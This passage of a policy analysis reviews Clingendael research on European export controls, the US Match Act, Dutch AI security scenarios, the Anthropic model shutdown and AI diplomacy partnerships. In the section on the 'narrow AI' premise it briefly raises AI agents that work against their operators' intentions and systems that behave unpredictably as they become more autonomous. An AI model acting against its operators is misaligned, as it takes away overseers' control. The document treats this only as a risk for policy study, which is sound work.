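Their main proposal is that technology holders, meaning states whose companies or institutes have advanced capabilities in a given technology, should move first. These states would agree on an approach among themselves and then take it to the rest of the EU, without waiting for consensus among all members.

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 already lets governments build on each other's national export controls. Under Article 9, a government that adopts a national control notifies the others. Once the Commission has published the national list, Article 10 allows other governments to require licences for the same items. The Netherlands had used Article 9 for chip equipment, and Spain had taken similar first steps on quantum technologies. Countries with few specialists could adopt the same controls without designing their own.

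The proposal is meant to allow faster action, which is in some tension with the warning about acting too soon. Quantum supply chains are still forming, and nobody yet knows where the choke points will be. A premature control could cut European firms off from partners and customers and cause them to lose their lead. It could also leave governments knowing less about rivals' research, because joint projects are a source of information. Researchers and start-ups were already holding back from work in adversary countries because they expected controls.

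A small coalition does not remove this danger, but it does leave the decision to governments that know the industry and would suffer much of the harm from a mistake. The paper also recommends separate rules for quantum sensing, communication and computing, because they are at different stages of development, and more openness for basic research than for practical applications. These limits would probably protect innovation more than the choice of who decides. Uncertainty about supply chains also makes it hard to carry out the paper's recommendation that Europe "identify and own choke points".

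National control over licensing is less of an obstacle, since the proposal needs no new powers for Brussels. In early 2024 the Netherlands and Sweden both supported more coordination but insisted that national governments keep the final say. The proposal's weakness is that Article 10 allows other member states to follow but does not oblige them to. Calcara and Doppen (2026) warn that divergent national controls could fragment the single market and weaken the EU's leverage with major powers. But *Governing Economic Security*, published by the Swedish institute SIEPS, also recommends building capacity in smaller coalitions, because member states are unwilling to hand such power to the Commission. These coalitions are second-best, but there is no obvious better arrangement that governments would accept.

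The most serious difficulty is that Washington prefers to deal with single states. The Dutch government first negotiated alone with the Americans, and favoured a European approach only after it realised that holding a choke point also attracted pressure. The three authors expect the United States to keep approaching individual governments whenever this suits it. They add that Eastern and Nordic members often accommodate Washington because they rely on American military power. A coalition on export controls cannot change that dependence.

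ECFR made a similar diagnosis in 2023, but it wanted the EU to begin by working out a clearer policy on China and a doctrine for strategic technology, so that Europeans could draw their own red lines. The Clingendael paper begins with the procedure, in the hope that shared interests will develop as it is used. ECFR was also more optimistic about European influence. It argued that American controls lose their effect when other countries' firms fill the gap, so Washington needs its allies and a united Europe could bargain. However, ECFR thought a Republican president might be more willing to use Europe's military dependence to make it comply.

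### Nexperia and the Match Act

China is a constant in the 2024 scenarios, but it also holds choke points. The Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned semiconductor company, because it feared dependence and the loss of technology and knowledge. The European Think Tank Network on China's *Fragmented Europe* (2026), for which Clingendael supplied the Dutch chapter, cites Nexperia and ASML as evidence that governments increasingly use dependencies as weapons.

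Pressure from the United States has grown too. Bruegel's *From strategy to doctrine* (2025) points out that the EU drew up its economic security strategy when transatlantic cooperation was close and now has to plan for American coercion as well. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Match Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). If they refused, the US Commerce Department would apply American rules to their equipment directly. The bill would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China, while Dutch rules restrict these exports only in part.

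In *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, van Gerven (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected to "cooperation by force" during a visit to Washington in June. On the same trip, Sjoerdsma formalised Dutch membership of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI and chip supply chains. The Netherlands had waited to sign until the EU was on board, so it was already coordinating more than in 2022.

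Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on POLITICO. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought further European support, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act over* (2026).

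This resembles the scenario in which EU countries coordinate and the United States acts alone. Germany has an industrial stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML, but the group also includes countries that are not obvious holders of the technology. Sweden's support is notable given what the 2024 report expected of Nordic countries. So far, though, these governments have united against another country's controls. The coalitions were meant to agree on controls of their own, which is harder because those would restrict their own exporters.

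The bill also raises a problem for the idea of indispensability. ASML is as close to irreplaceable as any European company, but this has not protected the Netherlands from coercion. The company's monopoly makes it worthwhile for Washington to try to decide who else may buy from it. Co-dependency could still deter the United States if Europe were prepared to withhold something in return. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* identifies united European action on export controls as the missing condition.

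By early December 2026 Congress had not passed the Match Act. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reporting, reports that supporters were trying to attach the act to the annual defence bill and hold a final vote before the holiday recess. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the act's restrictions would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that they would also push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster.

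## Artificial intelligence in diplomacy and national security

The Netherlands controls an essential step in making advanced chips, but it depends on American companies for the most advanced AI models that run on them. Okano-Heijmans has studied this dependence for the Dutch intelligence service (AIVD) and the foreign ministry. She and three colleagues wrote *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025) for the AIVD and the RDI, the Dutch authority for digital infrastructure. The November 2025 report examines how AI could threaten or strengthen Dutch national security over the next three to five years.

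### Three scenarios for Dutch security

The paper is based on interviews with experts, a literature review and a workshop held in spring 2025 with people from think tanks, government and the AI sector. It uses foresight, a method that describes several possible futures without predicting which one will happen.

They built the scenarios from two uncertainties. The first is how much access the Netherlands, the EU and the public will have to the most advanced AI. The second is how widespread AI will become, which depends largely on whether AI agents (systems that pursue a goal without a human command for each action) live up to their makers' promises. Combining the two gave four possible futures, and the authors developed the three that differ most from the present:

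- **Open models spread.** Anyone can obtain powerful AI, including criminals and terrorists. A swarm of drones that steers itself around jamming hits five container ships in the port of Rotterdam, and the police cannot tell who sent it.
- **Agents are everywhere.** Europe has competitive AI of its own, but technology changes too fast for governments to regulate. Dutch hospitals automate triage and halve waiting times, while many junior lawyers and programmers lose their work.
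- **Europe depends on the United States or China.** President Trump threatens to cut off American AI unless the EU gives up Chinese technology and most of its AI rules, and the EU complies. China uses software updates to take control of Russian industry.

The authors then estimated the impact of each scenario on the six interests in the Dutch national security strategy of 2023.

| National security interest | Open models spread | Agents are everywhere | Europe depends on the US or China |
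|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Medium | Medium | High |
| People's physical safety | Medium | Medium | High |
| Economy | Medium | Medium | High |
| Ecology | Medium | High | High |
| Stability of society and politics | Medium | High | High |
| Legal order between states | Low | High | High |

The dependence scenario gets a high rating on all six interests, but AI is also very widespread in it, so dependence alone cannot explain the result. Comparing the columns helps separate the two uncertainties. When AI becomes more widespread and Europe keeps its access, the ratings rise for ecology, social stability and the legal order. When Europe then loses access, they rise for territory, physical safety and the economy. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the scenarios also differ in other ways, such as the quality of open models.

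The authors left out one future, in which Europe has little access to advanced AI but AI changes society more slowly. They considered this future closest to the situation at the time. Including it would have been useful, because without it the table has no rating for the present to compare with the others.

### Where the authors see the risk

Gomes and colleagues see the real risk in "how governments, companies and citizens embed AI into society", not in the technology itself. They expect AI to worsen existing problems such as disinformation, inequality and social instability. They also warn that open models make misuse easier, including in cyberattacks and biotechnology, and that AI agents are less predictable than earlier systems.

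They are sceptical of rules that classify AI models by the computing power used to develop them. The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose a "systemic risk". They expect the threshold to become useless soon, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and that developers of models above it can ask for an exemption. The Act could therefore still work after the threshold becomes useless, but the Commission would have to judge more models case by case.

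In 2025 the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, several industry groups and the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in implementing all or part of the Act. Despite their criticism, Gomes and colleagues wanted "strong opposition" to such calls. They also pointed out that the Act covers only part of an increasingly automated society, and proposed a right to deal with a human in some settings, such as a court or a shop.

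Their other recommendations follow from the scenarios:

- The EU should license and register high-risk autonomous products, such as advanced drones and humanoid robots.
- Independent auditors should check software updates for any machine that can move by itself.
- Governments should teach media literacy, enforce the EU's Digital Services Act and set up rapid alerts for disinformation.
- Humans should keep the decision in health care, justice and welfare wherever nobody can ensure that an algorithm is fair.
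- The Netherlands should raise spending on research and development from 2.23% of GDP in 2023 to at least 3%, and invest in industries where it is already strong.
- A minister of digital affairs under the prime minister's office should coordinate policy and keep watch on new technology.

Auditing updates is one of the more practical proposals. It addresses a specific weakness, that a supplier or hacker could use an update to change thousands of machines at once, and resembles the safety checks governments already require for cars and food.

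### The "narrow AI" premise

Gomes and colleagues describe all recent breakthroughs as "narrow AI", by which they mean statistical models that predict well in the specific domain they were trained for. They exclude artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI at least as intelligent and adaptable as humans across most tasks.

The label already fitted poorly in 2025. The same report discusses language models that search the web and operate image generators, agents that make plans, and European rules for "general-purpose" AI. The label fits even less well in 2026, when one model can write software, look for security flaws in it and carry out long tasks as an agent. The Dutch state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty told parliament in August 2026 that advanced models let attackers find and exploit software flaws much faster and on a larger scale than before (Aerdts,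 2026). None of this requires AGI, but a security service that thinks of AI as a collection of specialised tools may underestimate how quickly a model's abilities spread from one field to another.

Leaving out AGI is easier to defend. Officials have to decide on licences, budgets and purchases for the next few years, and most of the recommendations make sense whether or not AGI arrives, though audited updates and human oversight would matter more if it did. A horizon of three to five years also lets officials check their assumptions before those assumptions are badly out of date.

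However, that horizon runs to 2028–2030, and experts disagree about whether AGI will arrive by then. Scenarios are meant for this kind of uncertainty, and a fourth one could have covered AGI without predicting its arrival. A month after the report appeared, the Dutch government (2025) described the contest between the United States and China as partly a race to be first to a breakthrough such as AGI.

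The scope also affects which harms the report covers. In all three scenarios, people misuse AI, governments exploit dependence or a system does its job badly. No agent works against its own operators' intentions, although the report lists unpredictability among its findings. Harry Verweij, the first Dutch special envoy on AI, later told the Dutch government's website that systems were behaving more unpredictably as they became more autonomous, and that even developers could not fully explain this behaviour. Okano-Heijmans's later work comes closer to this problem. In April 2026, *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) recommended that Dutch AI research concentrate on preventing risks in systems such as large language models, including problems of human control and alignment (making a system reliably act as its developers intend).

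### The Anthropic shutdown and the cloud

Seven months after the scenario report, Dutch users did lose access to two American AI models. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone to ensure it complied. According to Aerdts, the Dutch government had received no warning.

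This event was much milder than the one in the scenario. Washington had since lifted the restrictions, and Aerdts expected little direct damage to Dutch business because enough good alternatives remained. Aerdts added that open models were coming close to the most advanced ones, whereas in the dependence scenario they remain far behind. But Aerdts confirmed that Europe had no model of its own at the level of Fable and Mythos. The shutdown therefore supports the concern about access more than the scenario's account of how bad the consequences would be.

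The Clingendael Institute lists Okano-Heijmans's comments in a *Het Financieele Dagblad* article of 16 June about the intervention. The headline advises users to make sure they can always switch to another AI model. Switching works well when a government blocks one company's products, but less well if the replacement is also American and Washington restricts the whole sector, or if both models run on the same American cloud.

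Okano-Heijmans and Gomes had already examined cloud computing in *Too late to act?* (2024), a Clingendael Institute policy brief. They argued that cloud sovereignty requires trust, security and a choice of suppliers as well as good technology, and that American services do not necessarily provide these. European alternatives were scarce and more limited. Governments also had to identify their sensitive data and find staff who could manage a mix of cloud systems. In April 2024 Okano-Heijmans presented the findings to the digital affairs committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, noting that a few American companies held 70–80% of the European cloud market.

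American providers have since begun to offer European customers "sovereign clouds". The Clingendael Institute's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) concluded that these products do not resolve the main concerns, data confidentiality and continuity of service. Keeping data centres in Europe is of limited help if the company that runs them has to obey American orders.

A Dutch cybersecurity act in force since 15 August 2026 requires operators of vital infrastructure to have a continuity plan. Aerdts explained that operators who rely on advanced AI models must take the possible loss of those models into account. The government gives advice but does not write the operators' exit plans.

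### Trusted AI partnerships

The scenario report deals mainly with protection at home. *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, March 2026), a brief written for the Dutch foreign ministry, covers AI diplomacy, meaning foreign policy that promotes a country's AI products, rules and partnerships abroad.

Their premise is that American and Chinese AI carries the values and political priorities of its makers, so countries that rely on it lose some control over their own future. China's rules require generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". In the United States, a July 2025 executive order aims to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government.

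The Chinese example is stronger because the rules apply directly to what the models produce. The American order concerns the government's own use of AI and does not tell companies what to sell abroad. The brief mentions that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and it counts opposition to AI surveillance and fully autonomous weapons among the "woke" values that Washington rejects. An American model may therefore reflect its company's values more than its government's. The argument about dependence does not require models to reflect their government's values, since a government can cut off access to a model whatever its values are.

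As an alternative, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues propose what they call trusted AI partnerships, which are packages of AI applications, infrastructure, training and governance help agreed with a partner country. Each package can draw on six components.

| Component | What it involves | Dutch contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Talent exchange and capacity building | Training, joint research and visas | AI research units in Delft and Amsterdam; Clingendael's academy |
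| Governance, regulation and auditing | Help with rules and human rights assessments | A public register of algorithms that the government uses |
| Sectoral AI applications | Tools for particular industries and services | Agriculture, cybersecurity, health care and education |
| AI infrastructure | Computing power, data centres, chips and energy | Data centres, networks and cables |
| Critical resources | Partnerships on raw materials | Investment and technology for extraction and processing |
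| Human-centred approach | Transparency, user control and freedom to change supplier | A policy of making government software open unless there is a reason not to |

The offer depends on the partner. With technologically advanced countries such as Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, the EU would jointly develop parts of the AI supply chain and agree on a common approach to governance. It would offer developing countries alternatives to the dominant models and training in how to govern and audit AI. India and Brazil are in both groups, and a country that builds its own technology may not want the package meant for developing partners.

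The method has six steps, adapted from Clingendael's matchmaking for Global Gateway. A government identifies its technological strengths, selects partner countries, assesses their needs, maps what competitors offer, pairs its strengths with those needs, and keeps the strategy up to date.

Indonesia, for example, is a key partner in Dutch trade and development policy and wants more digital autonomy. Earlier Clingendael research found demand there for agricultural technology and cybersecurity, two areas in which the Netherlands is strong. A partnership might combine a Dutch tool for detecting crop disease, an open model that Indonesian developers can adapt, and training for the officials who have to audit it.

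The March brief explores steps for the Netherlands but does not map competitors' offers, which is a problem because price matters so much to Indonesia. The earlier research did map them, but for digital technology in general. Without a comparison of AI products and prices, the Dutch cannot know whether Indonesia would choose theirs.

### Does Europe have an offer that others want?

Europe's strongest offer in AI is its applications. Dutch companies know agriculture, logistics and health technology well, and a farmer may care more about whether a tool works on local crops than about which model it uses. Okano-Heijmans and her colleagues acknowledge that some of these sectors have not yet adopted AI widely, so part of this offer is still only potential.

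The position is much weaker in the underlying models and computing power. In June 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 80%. Aerdts had no newer figures to confirm this. The Dutch government told parliament in March 2026 that it had no room in its budget to join a European tender for "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, and in August it still wanted the market to pay for them in full. Verweij thinks Europe is unlikely to match the investments of the big technology companies.

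If a Dutch application supplied through the partnerships ran on an American model, Indonesia would still depend on American technology, and also on a Dutch supplier. Heijmans and colleagues recommend open models and European models, such as those of the French company Mistral. Open models give users more control, but some of the strongest come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, so using them does not always avoid Chinese technology.

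Evidence of demand is also thin. Clingendael found that agricultural technology and cybersecurity were in demand in all six countries it examined: Indonesia, South Africa, India, Kenya, Egypt and Vietnam. Health and educational technology were close behind. But these are needs for types of technology, and a country that needs better cybersecurity may buy it from any supplier. Clingendael itself reported that South Africa preferred Chinese offers.

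The evidence of interest in European rules is stronger. The Dutch government cites South Korea's AI law and a Brazilian bill as examples of legislation that uses the EU's AI Act as a reference. Help with governance is therefore probably the most distinctive part of the offer, though it will earn Dutch companies less than selling software.

In the April report, also for the foreign ministry, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues looked at how four other countries approach AI. The United Kingdom seeks American investment and has no AI-specific law, but its AI Security Institute does strong research on risk. Denmark focuses on the public sector, where it hopes to save 50 million working hours a year by 2035. France has set aside almost €2.5 billion and coordinates existing bodies instead of creating a central one. Singapore focuses on a few sectors and develops tools for testing AI.

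The authors considered most of these policies too new to evaluate, but they found Singapore the closest match for a small country with limited resources. They advised the Netherlands to invest in its own niches rather than join the race to spend huge sums on general AI, partly because of fears of an "AI bubble". This is a fairly modest form of technological leadership, which would help Dutch exporters but would not give Europe a replacement for Fable or Mythos.

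### The Dutch strategy of July 2026

On 3 July 2026, three weeks after the Anthropic shutdown, the Dutch cabinet sent parliament its international AI strategy, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*. The strategy sets three goals: a more competitive AI sector, greater sovereignty, and responsible and safe use of AI.

Much of the Dutch government's approach to AI resembles the work of Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors. The government wants to promote Dutch AI companies in sectors such as agriculture, logistics and health, reduce risky dependencies, and encourage open and European language models. It hopes Europe can offer an alternative to countries that lack their own AI capacity. It considers complete independence neither feasible nor desirable, and prefers to invest where the Netherlands is or could become indispensable.

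The strategy and the March brief also differ. The government's sovereignty goal includes securing access to the most advanced models, which for now means foreign ones, whereas the brief concentrates on alternatives to them. The two aims are compatible, but they compete for money and diplomatic attention. The strategy also has no equivalent of the six components and does not specify which developing countries should get which package.

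On safety, the government goes further than the 2025 scenario report. It names systems that behave unpredictably as a risk in their own right, and it is considering a Dutch AI safety institute. It also wants to explore "compute governance", or oversight of the powerful infrastructure that AI runs on, with like-minded countries. The scenario report's doubts about computing thresholds apply only partly to this. As models become more efficient, it is harder to judge them by their computing power, but large data centres remain easier to find and inspect than software.

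The similarities do not show that Clingendael influenced the strategy, which does not mention the institute. Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026), the three members of government responsible, wrote in their covering letter that the strategy carries out a parliamentary motion of May 2024. The cabinet was already working on it in December 2025, three months before the March brief, and said then that it was being guided by the advice of the Advisory Council on International Affairs. The foreign ministry did commission both of Clingendael's 2026 studies while the government was preparing the strategy, so officials probably knew them. But several other Dutch reports had also recommended concentrating on national strengths, and the government could have taken the idea from any of them.

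Verweij is now responsible for carrying out the strategy. The cabinet will report to parliament on progress every two years, which is a long interval for AI policy given that the Anthropic shutdown began and ended within a single summer.
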